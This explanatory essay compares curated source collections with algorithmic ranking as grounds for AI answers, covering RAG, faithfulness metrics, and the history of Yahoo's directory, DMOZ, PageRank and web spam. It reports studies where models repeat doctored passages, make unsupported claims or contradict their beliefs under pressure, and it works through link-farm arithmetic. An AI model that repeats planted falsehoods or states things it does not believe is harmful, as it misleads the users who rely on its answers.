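# Curated source lists and algorithmic ranking as grounds for AI answers

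## What does it mean to ground an AI's answers in sources?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it learned in training is stored in its numerical parameters, where facts are hard to look up, correct or trace to their origin. The usual remedy is grounding, which means making the model base its answer on documents supplied to it, and not only on what it learned in training. In a widely used method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and used Wikipedia as the supply of documents. Chat assistants now do much the same with the live web.

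The documents behind an AI's answers can come from a collection that people vet in advance or from an algorithm that ranks whatever pages a search engine holds. The same choice arose earlier on the web, when search engines displaced directories that people had compiled by hand. It matters more for AI answers than it did for web search. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* that a search engine gives its user a ranked list of links to inspect, while a language model returns a single composed answer.

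### One question, from query to citation

Google's developer documentation follows the question "Who won the euro 2024?" through Gemini, the company's family of language models. The model first determines whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the company's model Claude searches for news, prices and other changing facts, but answers questions about settled knowledge from its training, without consulting a source.

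If a search seems useful, the model writes the query. Gemini turned the football question into "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", a harmless change, but rewriting can go further. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* help page, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. The system searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results come back, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user typed neither phrase, but both limit what the system can find.

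The query then goes to an index, a stored copy of documents that software has prepared for fast searching. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They did the same with each question. Their system ranked a chunk z for a question x by the formula

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

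where d(z) and q(x) are the two vectors and their product is larger the better they match. Nothing in the formula stands for whether the chunk is correct. The researchers had dealt with that, as far as they dealt with it at all, by picking Wikipedia. Commercial search engines use more signals, though OpenAI describes its own only as "a number of factors".

Next comes a cut. Lewis and colleagues kept the top five or ten chunks in training, and whatever ranked lower had no influence on the answer. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they enter the text it works from. The model then reads what is left. In one version of the 2020 system, the probability of an answer y was a weighted average over the surviving chunks,

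p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

so that a chunk counted in proportion to its match with the question. Today's systems often just paste the passages into the prompt. Either way the model's training does not switch off. The 2020 system answered 11.8% of questions in one test set correctly when no retrieved chunk contained the answer.

Finally, the system writes its reply and attaches citations. In Gemini's reply, the sentence about Spain's 2–1 win over England had a link to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record number of titles, had a link to UEFA.

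| Step | What the algorithm decides | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Query writing | Whether to search, and in what words | The user's wording; the developer's standing instructions; a cap on searches |
| Search over the index | Which stored documents come close to the query | What goes into the index; whether a site's owner admits the crawler |
| Ranking | The order of the results | The choice of signals; lists of favoured or excluded sites |
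| Selection | Which passages survive the cut | The size of the cut |
| Reading | How closely the answer follows the passages | An instruction to stay within them |
| Answer and citation | The wording, and which link goes with which sentence | An editor's review; a reader who opens the link |

Most of the human influence comes before anyone asks a question. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* that errors and biases from the separate stages can compound, which makes them hard to trace.

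### Curated corpus and open web

A curated corpus is a closed collection of documents that people have vetted, outside which the system does not search. In open-web retrieval an algorithm may select any page that a search engine has indexed. Einarsson and colleagues set the two side by side at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. They put the same 287 questions to a Gemini-based system twice. In one mode it drew on about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. In the other it ran its own web searches. (The web mode answered more of the questions, from weaker sources.)

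Both modes combined human curation with algorithmic ranking. Software picked the passages from the Icelandic archive, using the same kind of vector matching as Lewis and colleagues. In the web mode, the prompt named preferred sites, though the model was free to ignore them. The modes therefore differed less in whether people or algorithms chose the sources than in how they set the limits within which an algorithm ranked.

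Most real systems fall between a curated source list and purely algorithmic ranking. At launch, ChatGPT's search function combined outside search providers with material supplied directly by partner publishers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*. Developers who use Anthropic's search tool can set a domain filter that either limits results to named sites or excludes those sites. A short enough list of permitted sites is close to a curated corpus, except that nobody has checked the individual pages. A milder option is a reliability prior, a number that moves a source up or down the ranking based on how much people generally trust it.

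### Four things "honest" can mean

Suppose someone asks when the bridge at Marrow Ferry, an invented town, opened. It opened in 1931, but the top-ranked page, on a hobbyist's local history site, gives 1913 because the hobbyist swapped two digits. The system answers 1913 and links to the page.

People who want "honest" AI answers may want any of four things, and this reply has three of them but lacks the fourth, truth. It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the source it cites, whether or not that source is right. The system also had no reason to abstain, which means to decline to answer when the available sources do not support an answer, because a source plainly supported this one. Finally, the reader can see where the date came from.

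An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source, as it would have been if the model had ignored the page and produced 1931 from its training. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a test of correctness alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that used its sources properly.

Models do not stay within their sources by default. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of three-part questions. On the uncovered parts, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims 71% of the time, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 90% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to admit gaps cut those rates to zero and 6%. The remaining errors were subtler, such as an answer that gave 6.5 as the required English test score when the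 material gave it only for "most programmes". The study is a pilot with 30 cases, all by one author, but the effect of the instruction is too large to attribute to noise.

A model may answer when it should abstain, or abstain when the supplied passages are sufficient. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) traces the first fault to training only on examples that the model should answer, because such training never penalises an unsupported answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures the second, known as over-abstention. The usual metrics can also score abstentions wrongly. RAGAS, an automatic measure of faithfulness, gives the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports. When Mohammadi tested it on twenty responses, it marked down all of them, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean, partly because it counted "I don't have that information"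 as an unsupported statement.

A link lets readers check a source that nobody else has checked. Anyone who opens the Marrow Ferry link will find a hobby site and may decide to look further. But they can't tell from the link that a county archive page with the right date ranked just below the cutoff.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, draw a line that everyday speech blurs. A truthful system states something only if it is true. An honest system states something only if it believes it. In their notation, for every statement S:

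- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Researchers can dispute whether a language model believes anything, so they need a working definition of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive, then tests whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Among the models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

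As the bridge example shows, this definition is an awkward fit for a system that looks things up. If the model reads the page and comes to believe that the bridge opened in 1913, its reply is honest but untruthful. If its training points firmly to 1931 but it repeats 1913 because its instructions require it to follow the sources, its reply is faithful to them but, on this definition, dishonest. The model could avoid dishonesty by writing "according to this site, the bridge opened in 1913", which is true, though readers might not notice the difference.

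Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, mainly because it can be applied without establishing what a system believes. They also observe that a company can mislead through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false. A RAG system can mislead in a similar way, because the software that picks the page is separate from the model that writes the sentence.

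Evans and colleagues set a modest standard, that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system of its time could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. If a falsehood is due to misleading information from other sources, they think it was probably not negligent and deserves no sanction. That seems fair to a developer who had no say in the sources, but it is harder to accept when the developer chose the index and the ranking. They themselves list retrieval from trusted sources among the ways to make AI more truthful.

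### Why faithfulness checks miss the choice of sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest definition of what such checks test. A statement s passes if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is a set of passages from a body of documents K. For the bridge, that sentence is "According to this page, the bridge opened in 1913", which any listener would agree to. The definition takes K as given, and Rashkin and colleagues say that source quality is out of scope and needs a separate measure. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of models, likewise scores accuracy "with respect to given context".

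An answer is sure to be true if it contains only what its sources support and what those sources support is true. A faithfulness check tests only the first condition, and better checking software cannot remove that logical limit. A perfectly faithful system therefore passes on any errors in the sources it uses. Improving faithfulness can even make this problem worse. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that earlier methods for keeping models from relying too heavily on their training also made them more likely to accept flawed documents.

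An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how much a system's answers depend on K. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model who held each post, first with the 2016 edition of Wikipedia as its index and then with the 2018 edition. With the 2016 index, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Someone who asked in 2018 and got the 2016 office-holder would have had a wrong answer that passes the "According to P" test. The researchers saw the result as good news because they could update the system without retraining it. It also means that whoever controls the index can determine much of what the system will assert.

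Telling a model to abstain when its sources are insufficient mostly guards against missing evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the relevant passage was removed, but 41.6% when a passage was doctored to support a wrong answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Stronger models may well do better, but a fluent false passage still appears to contain enough information to answer. Comparing each answer with what the model would have said without the passages cut the rate of answering to 13.3%, but also removed many correct answers. A variant that kept more of the correct answers failed whenever the model's memory and the doctored passage shared the same mistake.

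### Coverage, resistance to manipulation and bias

Since faithfulness cannot rank one supply of sources above another, a comparison needs measures that apply to the supply itself.

Coverage is the share of questions, or of the web, for which a collection holds usable material. The Icelandic archive stops in 2013, so it did not cover much of what people were asking about the 2026 referendum on EU accession talks. Coverage also matters because a system can easily meet the other standards by saying very little. Evans and colleagues note that a system that never states anything is perfectly truthful and honest, and a model that states only what a tiny corpus supports comes close to that.

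Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for someone with a stake in the answer to get a page into the model's sources or push a rival's page out. With a curated corpus, that person has to get the change past an editor or become an editor, while on the open web they may only need to make a page rank highly.

Bias is a systematic tilt in the selection of sources, by political outlook, language, region or type of publisher. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because a tilt is always relative to a baseline. Einarsson and colleagues matched the news outlets that their web mode cited to a national survey of who reads them, and compared those readers' politics with the population's. Someone who used expert opinion or the balance of seats in parliament as the baseline could reach a different verdict on the same citations.

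## Why did search engines replace curated directories?

In the 1990s people found websites mainly by browsing directories, in which editors had sorted sites by subject, or by typing words into search engines. For some years the directories were the better tool. By 2002 even Yahoo, which owned the best-known directory, had put search results ahead of directory listings, and by 2017 the two largest directories had closed.

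Directory editors could judge websites well enough, but the web grew faster than they could judge it. Google found a way to use the judgements that people were already making whenever they linked from their own web pages to others.

### How the Yahoo Directory worked

David Filo and Jerry Yang, two graduate students at Stanford, started Yahoo in 1994 as a list of their favourite sites. It grew into a tree of categories, seven or more levels deep in places. A chess player would open Recreation, then Games, then Board Games, then Chess, and choose from the links there.

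A site's owner submitted it for listing, and a Yahoo employee, called a surfer, looked at it and decided where in the directory tree it belonged. (Yahoo later charged $299 for a review.) A former surfer wrote in KQED's *The Way We Were* (2014) that there were over 100 surfers, many of whom had worked in bookshops and libraries. They spent thousands of hours arguing about where to put things and what to call them, such as whether sites opposed to abortion belonged under "pro-life" or "anti-abortion", and whether to call a country Burma or Myanmar. A search engine mostly avoids such decisions because the user supplies the words.

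Curated directories suited a small web. According to the National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005), the number of websites doubled every three months between mid-1993 and the end of 1995, and about every ten months in the late 1990s. A fixed staff cannot keep up with such growth. Steve Berlin, the first surfer Yahoo hired full time, told KQED that more sites were "falling through the cracks" than getting into the directory. Existing entries also decayed as sites moved or vanished, leaving dead links. Sherman (2000), in *Humans Do It Better*, adds a business reason: by 1997 Yahoo was spending heavily on shopping, personal home pages and local sites, while the directory languished.

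### How DMOZ worked

Rich Skrenta and Bob Truel, two engineers at Sun Microsystems, thought Yahoo had too few people editing its directory. On 5 June 1998 they opened a rival directory that volunteers could edit, modelled on open-source software. They called it GnuHoo, then NewHoo. Netscape, the browser company, bought it that autumn and renamed it the Open Directory Project, and AOL soon acquired it by buying Netscape. Most people called it DMOZ, after its web address.

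Volunteers applied to edit a particular category. In the early days editors picked a category and filled it with links, but by 2000 the project was accepting fewer than one application in five. New editors started with a small part of the directory and had to do well there before taking on more. Several editors often worked in the same category and checked one another's listings. They argued over policy in private forums, which collected more than 100,000 posts in their first year. Senior volunteers called meta editors reviewed applications and handled complaints, including claims that editors favoured their own sites.

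DMOZ also partly automated its handling of dead links. A program called Robozilla periodically visited the listed sites and flagged any that seemed to have moved or disappeared. Flagged sites went back into a queue, where an editor could investigate and then repair or delete the entry.

The founders shrewdly gave the data away. Any site could republish the directory for free if every page credited DMOZ and linked to the form for becoming an editor. When the search company Lycos began to feature DMOZ listings in April 1999, some of its visitors saw that link and signed up. AltaVista, AOL and dozens of others later used the listings too. Google launched its own version in 2000, which kept DMOZ's categories but sorted the sites within each one by PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance. Under "airlines", American, United, Delta and British Airways came first, whereas an alphabetical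 list would have begun with Adria Airways of Slovenia. Sherman quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin explaining that the directory had "very useful information" but was "tedious to browse".

| Date | Listings | Categories | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 27,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Autumn 1998 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| April 1999 | 430,000 | 65,000 | 8,000 |
| July 2000 | 1.5 million | 240,000 | 22,000 |
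| December 2003 | 4 million | | |
| April 2013 | 5.17 million | 1.02 million | 97,584 (everyone who had ever edited) |
| October 2015 | 4.00 million | 1.03 million | |

In July 2000, Sherman wrote that directories compiled by people were "toppling" search engines as the main gateways to the internet. It was reasonable then to expect the volunteers to win, but the project's growth was about to slow. The first million listings had taken sixteen months and the second ten, but the third took fifteen months and the fourth two years. The editor counts in the table also overstate the number of active editors in later years, because they include people who had long since left. In August 2006 about 7,330 editors were active, each with well over 500 listings to look after on average.

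### The case against lists and against keywords

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They granted that lists maintained by people "cover popular topics effectively", but objected that such lists are subjective, expensive to build and maintain, slow to improve, and unable to cover every esoteric topic. They offered no data for these claims. DMOZ, a directory that opened the same year, partly met the objection about cost by using unpaid volunteers. There were so many volunteers that they could also cover more obscure subjects than Yahoo's staff. But they could not make the directory less subjective, and its slowing growth after 2000 suggests that speed remained a problem.

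Brin and Page wrote more about the faults of existing search engines. In November 1997, they reported, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its own name. A search for "Bill Clinton" on one major engine returned a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks".

That result came from how these engines matched pages to queries. The standard method turned the query and each page into vectors of word counts and ranked the page closest to the query highest, so a page with almost no words except those in the query did very well. The method also relied on what a page's owner chose to write, and some owners added words purely to attract visitors.

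As the web grew, keyword matching got worse, and a bigger index couldn't fix it. One of the first search engines had indexed 110,000 pages and other documents in 1994, while the largest index of late 1997 held about 100 million. Tens of thousands of pages might be slightly relevant to a common query, but people still looked at only the first few tens of results. Brin and Page concluded that a search engine should put the best pages at the top, even if it missed some relevant ones. This is close to what a directory editor does, and it requires evidence of quality that the page's owner doesn't control, which Brin and Page took from links.

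### How PageRank works

The simplest way to use links is to count them, as scholars count citations. PageRank refines the count so that a link is worth more if it comes from an important page, and less if that page has many other links.

Brin and Page explain PageRank with an imaginary "random surfer" who browses the web forever. At each step the surfer usually clicks a random link on the current page, but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank, r(p), is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

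We get the formula by adding up the ways the surfer can reach page p. Let N be the number of pages, α the probability that the surfer clicks a link, and ω(q) the number of links on page q.

- To arrive by a jump, the surfer must get bored, with probability 1 − α, and then land on p out of N pages. That contributes (1 − α)/N.
- To arrive from a page q that links to p, the surfer must be on q, with probability r(q), click a link, with probability α, and pick the link to p out of the ω(q) available. That contributes α · r(q)/ω(q).

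Together, with the sum running over every page q that links to p, this gives

r(p) = α Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The same equation for all pages at once is

r = αTr + (1 − α)/N,

where r is the list of scores and T is a table whose entry for row p and column q is 1/ω(q) if q links to p, and zero otherwise. The last term is added to every page's score. This is the notation of Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, who went on to change that last term so that only pages checked by people receive it. Brin and Page call the probability d and usually set it to 0.85. Their printed formula leaves out the division by N, so its scores can't add up to one, as they state that the scores do.

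Each page's score depends on other pages' scores. To calculate them in practice, a computer starts by giving every page the same score, then applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

In a simplified version of the Marrow Ferry bridge example, the web has only four pages. The town's home page links to the hobbyist's history page, which has the wrong date for the bridge. The history page links back to the town's page. The county archive, which has the right date, also links to the town's page. A blog links to both the town's page and the archive, and no page links to the blog. With α = 0.85, the last term is 0.15/4 = 0.0375.

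| Page | Links to | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Hobbyist | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.388 | 0.471 |
| Hobbyist | Town | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| Archive | Town | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Blog | Town, archive | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The town's and the hobbyist's scores swing up and down at first because each passes its score to the other. They take about sixteen rounds to come within 0.01 of their final values. The hobbyist's final score is 0.85 × 0.471 + 0.0375 = 0.438, and the archive's is 0.85 × 0.0375/2 + 0.0375 = 0.053.

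The hobbyist and the archive have one incoming link each, so a plain count would tie them. PageRank gives the hobbyist eight times the archive's score because the hobbyist's link comes from the page at the centre of this small web. The calculation doesn't use the date the bridge opened. If the town's webmaster added a link to the archive, the archive would lead by 0.254 to 0.238.

PageRank still relied on people to choose sources. Dempsey, in *Curating the web*, points out that Google's service rested on the combined choices of everyone who made links, rather than those of a team of compilers. The directories' editors were among these people. Brin and Page use Yahoo as an example. They say that a page with only one link pointing to it, from Yahoo's home page, is probably worth a look, because Yahoo would be unlikely to link to a poor or broken page.

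Google also took descriptions of pages from the links pointing to them. The clickable words of a link often describe the target page better than the page's own text does, so Google indexed those words as if they belonged to the target. Its crawl of 24 million pages yielded 259 million of these pieces of link text, about eleven per page. Each was a little like a directory entry, written for free by someone who usually wasn't trying to help a search engine.

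PageRank dealt with most of the complaints about lists. A medium-sized workstation could compute it for 26 million pages in a few hours, and an obscure page could get a score without any editor hearing of it. The complaint about subjectivity is harder to resolve. Brin and Page call PageRank "an objective measure of its citation importance", which is fair in the sense that anyone who runs the calculation on the same links will get the same scores. But the links themselves are as subjective as any editor's choices, and people can create them in bulk to push a page up the ranking.

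### How much of the web did each cover?

Early search engines covered much less of the web than their users probably assumed. To measure that coverage, Lawrence and Giles (1999), in *Accessibility of Information On the Web*, first estimated the size of the web. They tried 3.6 million random internet addresses and found a web server at one in every 269, which implied 16 million servers in all. After they removed printers, routers, empty placeholders and the like, 2.8 million remained. They crawled 2,500 of these and found an average of 289 pages on each, which implied a total of about 800 million pages.

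Northern Light, the search engine with the largest index, held 128 million pages, or 16% of the total. Lawrence and Giles compared ten other engines with it by running 1,050 real queries. Google, then still a prototype, covered 7.8%, and all eleven engines together covered 42%. In December 1997 the best single engine had covered about a third of a much smaller web, so the search engines were falling behind too.

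The total is uncertain because a few giant sites hold a large part of the web's pages, and a sample of 2,500 servers can easily miss them. ONLINE, a trade magazine, also warned that the press had often misreported the study, which included many qualifications. For example, the 16% is the share of pages that Northern Light covered, not the share of questions it could answer. Lawrence and Giles themselves thought a fairly small index could satisfy most queries.

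Nobody seems to have measured the directories as carefully, but a rough estimate is possible. DMOZ reached 4 million listings in December 2003. In August of that year, the AltaVista search engine had indexed 31 million sites, which Gyöngyi and colleagues used in their experiments. The number of DMOZ listings was about 13% of the number of sites AltaVista had indexed.

The true figure could be well above or below that. Some of DMOZ's 4 million listings pointed to pages within a site, so they covered fewer than 4 million sites. In an extreme case, a news service run by Skrenta, DMOZ's co-founder, had more than 17,000 listings by 2007. AltaVista's count of 31 million sites also missed some. But many of the sites it did count were empty or spam, and an editor would have been right to leave them out. DMOZ's share of the sites worth listing was therefore higher than its share of all sites.

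The same calculation for early 1999 divides DMOZ's 430,000 listings by the 2.8 million servers that Lawrence and Giles counted, which gives 15%. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because one server can host several sites. DMOZ had grown ninefold in under five years, but there is no sign that its share of the web had risen.

The gap is far larger when measured in pages. Google had indexed more than 3 billion documents by 2003, at least 750 for every DMOZ listing. A listing normally pointed to a site's front page, and the user had to search from there. This was fine for someone who wanted a good site about chess, but much less useful for someone who wanted the date of a bridge, which might appear on one page deep inside a site that an editor had filed under "Local history".

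In 1999, search engines and directories were both falling behind the growth of the web, but only search engines could catch up by buying machines. A directory needed more people to grow, and then needed them to stay and maintain what they had built. Brin and Page had expected the cost of storing and indexing text to fall relative to the amount of text, and it did. According to the National Research Council, Google's index grew from 24 million pages in 1998 to over 1.3 billion at the end of 2000 and over 8 billion in November 2004.

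### Did browsing lead people to better pages?

Low coverage might have been acceptable if browsing a directory had led people to better pages. The most direct evidence comes from a controlled comparison reported in *Interactive Internet search* (Bruza, McArthur and Dennis, 2000) and again in *Web searching* (Dennis, Bruza and McArthur, 2002). Participants looked for information with Google, Yahoo's directory, or the Hyperindex browser, which suggested phrases for refining a query. Independent judges rated the relevance of the documents that participants opened, and the researchers timed each stage of the search. Participants also monitored a series of digits as they searched, so that the researchers could measure mental effort.

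The directory did no better than Google on relevance, and it took longer. This weakens the argument that a tree of categories helps people who don't know which words to type. The tool that suggested phrases did help participants find more relevant documents, particularly when a good query was hard to think of, and it took only a little extra time when they decided for themselves when to stop. AI systems that rewrite a user's question before searching do something similar.

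The experiment's judges rated whether documents were relevant, but an editor's vetting is supposed to make them more reliable. A page that gives the wrong date for the bridge is still relevant to a question about the bridge. The experiment also used Yahoo's directory when people were already complaining about its upkeep, and it didn't test DMOZ. The results are good evidence that browsing was a slow way to find relevant pages, but they don't show whether the pages in a directory were more accurate.

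### How the directories closed

Yahoo had long supplemented its directory with results from outside search engines, and in 2000 it chose Google to supply them. In October 2002, Yahoo made results gathered by software its main results. Sullivan (2017), in *RIP DMOZ*, attributes the change to Google's ability to search every page and still return results with the relevance that people associated with directories, when users had previously had to choose between the two. Berlin told KQED that Google had made the directory "basically redundant".

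Yahoo also had a financial reason to demote its directory. A directory sends visitors to other people's sites, and Yahoo's managers preferred to keep them on Yahoo Finance, Yahoo Sports and the company's other products. They moved the directory further and further down the home page. Yahoo announced in September 2014 that it would close the directory, and did so that December.

DMOZ declined more slowly. Its main server failed in October 2006, and editors couldn't make changes for two months. AOL gave the project less money and fewer staff over time, and volunteers wrote some of the maintenance tools. Google shut its copy of the directory in July 2011. DMOZ still had 5.17 million listings in April 2013, but lost more than a fifth of them in the next two and a half years. AOL then withdrew its support, and DMOZ closed on 17 March 2017, three days later than planned, as Search Engine Land's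 *DMOZ has officially closed after nearly 19 years* reported. Some of its community carried on with a successor, Curlie, which uses the same hierarchy.

Academic directories struggled too, although they had no shopping pages to compete with. Universities in Britain had built "subject gateways", in which specialists selected and catalogued websites for students and researchers. These eventually merged into a service called Intute. Dempsey records that its funder, JISC, cut its funding. A curated collection needs funding for as long as it runs, and none of these found a lasting sponsor.

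### What directories still did better

Directories had a smaller share of dead links than search engines. DMOZ's marketing director told Sherman that fewer than 0.5% of its links were dead. In February 1999, Lawrence and Giles checked the results of eleven search engines and found that between 2.2% and 14% of the links were dead, with Google at 7%. DMOZ's figure came from its own staff, while outsiders measured the search engines, so the true gap may be smaller. But DMOZ's links were easier to maintain because it had only a few hundred thousand at that time, while Northern Light had 128 million pages.

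Editors also kept out junk that was hard to recognise by its links and words alone. *Does the Open Directory Project in its current form still deserve a link*, a page on a Georgia State University site, praises DMOZ for excluding content farms and sellers of ready-made term papers. It adds that students new to a subject could leave part of the difficult work of evaluating sources to named editors. But the National Research Council judged that web directories often described their entries less completely and less reliably than professional librarians would have.

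A careful editor could check the person behind a page. Steven Kassel edited more than two dozen of DMOZ's finance and tax categories. If a site offered to represent people with tax problems, Kassel wanted to see that its owner was licensed to do so, for example as an attorney or accountant, and otherwise left the site out or moved it elsewhere. PageRank makes no such check, and an unlicensed adviser can attract links as easily as a licensed one. But the rule was Kassel's own, and DMOZ did not require other editors to be as careful.

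## Were directories or search engines easier to manipulate and more biased?

Steven Kassel used his discretion to keep unlicensed tax advisers out of DMOZ, and a dishonest editor could have used the same discretion to keep out a competitor. But to abuse a directory, a person had to become an editor or get past one, whereas anyone could publish pages designed to rank well in a search engine. Search engines were therefore much easier for outsiders to manipulate. Insiders had power over both, and those at a search company could use it with less risk of being noticed.

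Bias is harder to compare. Anyone could read a directory's categories and count its listings, so people could at least check it for bias. The main criticism of search engines was that they made popular sites even more popular, but the studies that tested this reached opposite conclusions.

### Editors with something to gain

At a San Francisco conference in November 1999, a participant said that a business rival had become a DMOZ editor and deleted all of her company's listings. Sherman reported her claim and two replies to it. One editor had never seen such behaviour and said that DMOZ kept logs for reviewing complaints. A former editor said that anyone caught favouring their own site would soon lose the position. Sherman thought that many complaints seemed to come from former editors or from site owners whom DMOZ had turned down. That may be true, but the victims of a corrupt editor would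 also be in that group.

DMOZ did have safeguards. Applicants had to disclose affiliations that might create a conflict of interest. From 2003, members of the public could report an abusive editor through an online form and track the complaint. Staff and senior editors could then restrict the editor's permissions or remove the editor.

A dishonest applicant could leave out an affiliation, though, and people with a business in a subject had the most reason to volunteer to edit it. The logs recorded who had deleted a listing, but not whether the stated reason was the real one. Staff and meta editors also discussed removing editors in a private forum without telling the accused, and DMOZ's rules barred them from explaining individual cases afterwards. Some editors found out only when they could no longer log in. Two who lost their accounts said their real offence was disagreeing with staff over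 policy, particularly on copyright. A meta editor blamed the confusion on false or misleading statements by former editors, and outsiders had no way to tell who was right.

The best-known case of apparent favouritism involves Topix, the news service run by Skrenta. It had 17,000 listings, roughly 0.4% of the directory, although DMOZ told site owners to submit a site to only one category. The number alone doesn't prove favouritism, because it doesn't show who added the listings, and a site that gathers news on many subjects may have a suitable page for thousands of categories. DMOZ had also openly allowed some self-listing. In its early years, staff gave representatives of CNN and Rolling Stone editing accounts so that they could list individual pages from their own sites. In January 2008 DMOZ removed the links to CNN articles because they were out of date and not worth maintaining.

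### What Yahoo's fee bought

Yahoo charged for access to its editors. InternetNews' *Yahoo! Offers to Speed Reviews for Fee* reported that businesses selling products online could at first pay $199 for a faster review, with no guarantee of a listing. ClickZ's *The Impact of Yahoo!'s Annual Listing Fee* dates this option to February 1999 and says site owners had lobbied for it because they were tired of waiting. In November 2000, Yahoo made a fee compulsory for its commercial categories. For sites submitted from 28 December 2001, the fee became annual, at $299, or $600 for adult sites.

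Under the annual fee, Yahoo dropped businesses that stopped paying, so a user who didn't find a shop in the directory could no longer assume that an editor had thought poorly of it. Editors still reviewed each site, wrote its description and could refuse it, although they accepted the vast majority. ClickZ expected Yahoo to keep sites like Amazon and eBay whether or not they paid, so any gaps would be among small firms with unusual products, which users would most need a directory to find.

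This was a mild form of corruption, since Yahoo published the price and left its non-commercial categories free. Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Directory Makes Changes & Further Directory Decline* (2005) reports that Yahoo began sorting listings by popularity and splitting long categories across several pages that year. A little-known business could then pay $299 and be listed on a page that few people reached.

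### Keyword stuffing

Search engines that matched words were easy to fool, as *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2004) shows. For each word in the query, they usually scored a page by multiplying two numbers: the word's share of the page's text and a measure of how rare the word was across the collection. Suppose "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of the collection's 40 documents. The page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. Its owner has little control over the second number but can raise the first by adding "apple" another 18 times. The word then makes up 24 of 48 words, and the score rises to 5.

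Some spammers dumped entire dictionaries into a page to match rare queries, for which few other pages competed. Others scattered phrases such as "cheap travel" through copied news articles, so that software looking for plain repetition would miss them. Page owners could hide the extra words from readers by printing them in white on a white background.

PageRank was supposed to help against spam, but six years after its publication, spam still reached the top search results. On 12 March 2004, seven of the top ten results for "kaiser pharmacy" on a major search engine had nothing to do with the pharmacies of Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider. The first result led to sites selling diet drugs and potency products.

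### The arithmetic of a link farm

A page's owner can't control other people's links, but can create more pages that link to the original one. A link farm is a group of pages created to raise the score of one target page. We can calculate its effect from the PageRank formula.

A page with no incoming links, like the blog in the Marrow Ferry example, gets the minimum score, m = (1 − α)/N. If it has only one outgoing link, it passes α · m to the page at the other end. A target with k such pages pointing to it therefore scores

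m + k · αm = (1 − α)(1 + αk)/N.

If k = 100 and α = 0.85, then 1 + αk = 86, so a hundred worthless pages raise the target's score to 86 times the minimum.

The spammer can do better by linking the target back to the boosting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) prove in *Link Spam Alliances* that the best single farm has these links. A fraction α² of the target's score returns to it through the boosting pages, then α² of that, and so on, which multiplies the total by 1/(1 − α²), or about 3.6. The paper also shows that two spammers can both gain by linking their targets to each other and dropping the links back to the boosting pages.

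| Arrangement | Target's score, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| No incoming links | 1 |
| 100 boosting pages link to the target | 86 |
| The same, with links back from the target | 310 |
| Two farms of 100, with their targets linked to each other | 573 for each target |

The partnership needs no new pages. It leaves the two farms' total score unchanged but reduces the share held by the boosting pages, which nobody is meant to visit, to the minimum possible.

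These are multiples of the minimum score. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N, or 6.7 times the minimum, so the simple farm brings its target to about 13 times the average. That could easily be enough to outrank honest pages that have only a few links each, though not to put an unknown travel agent above American Airlines. A spammer who wants a higher score can add pages, limited mainly by time and the cost of domain names and hosting. Farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, but falling prices had made them "very common" by 2004.

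### Directory listings became worth stealing

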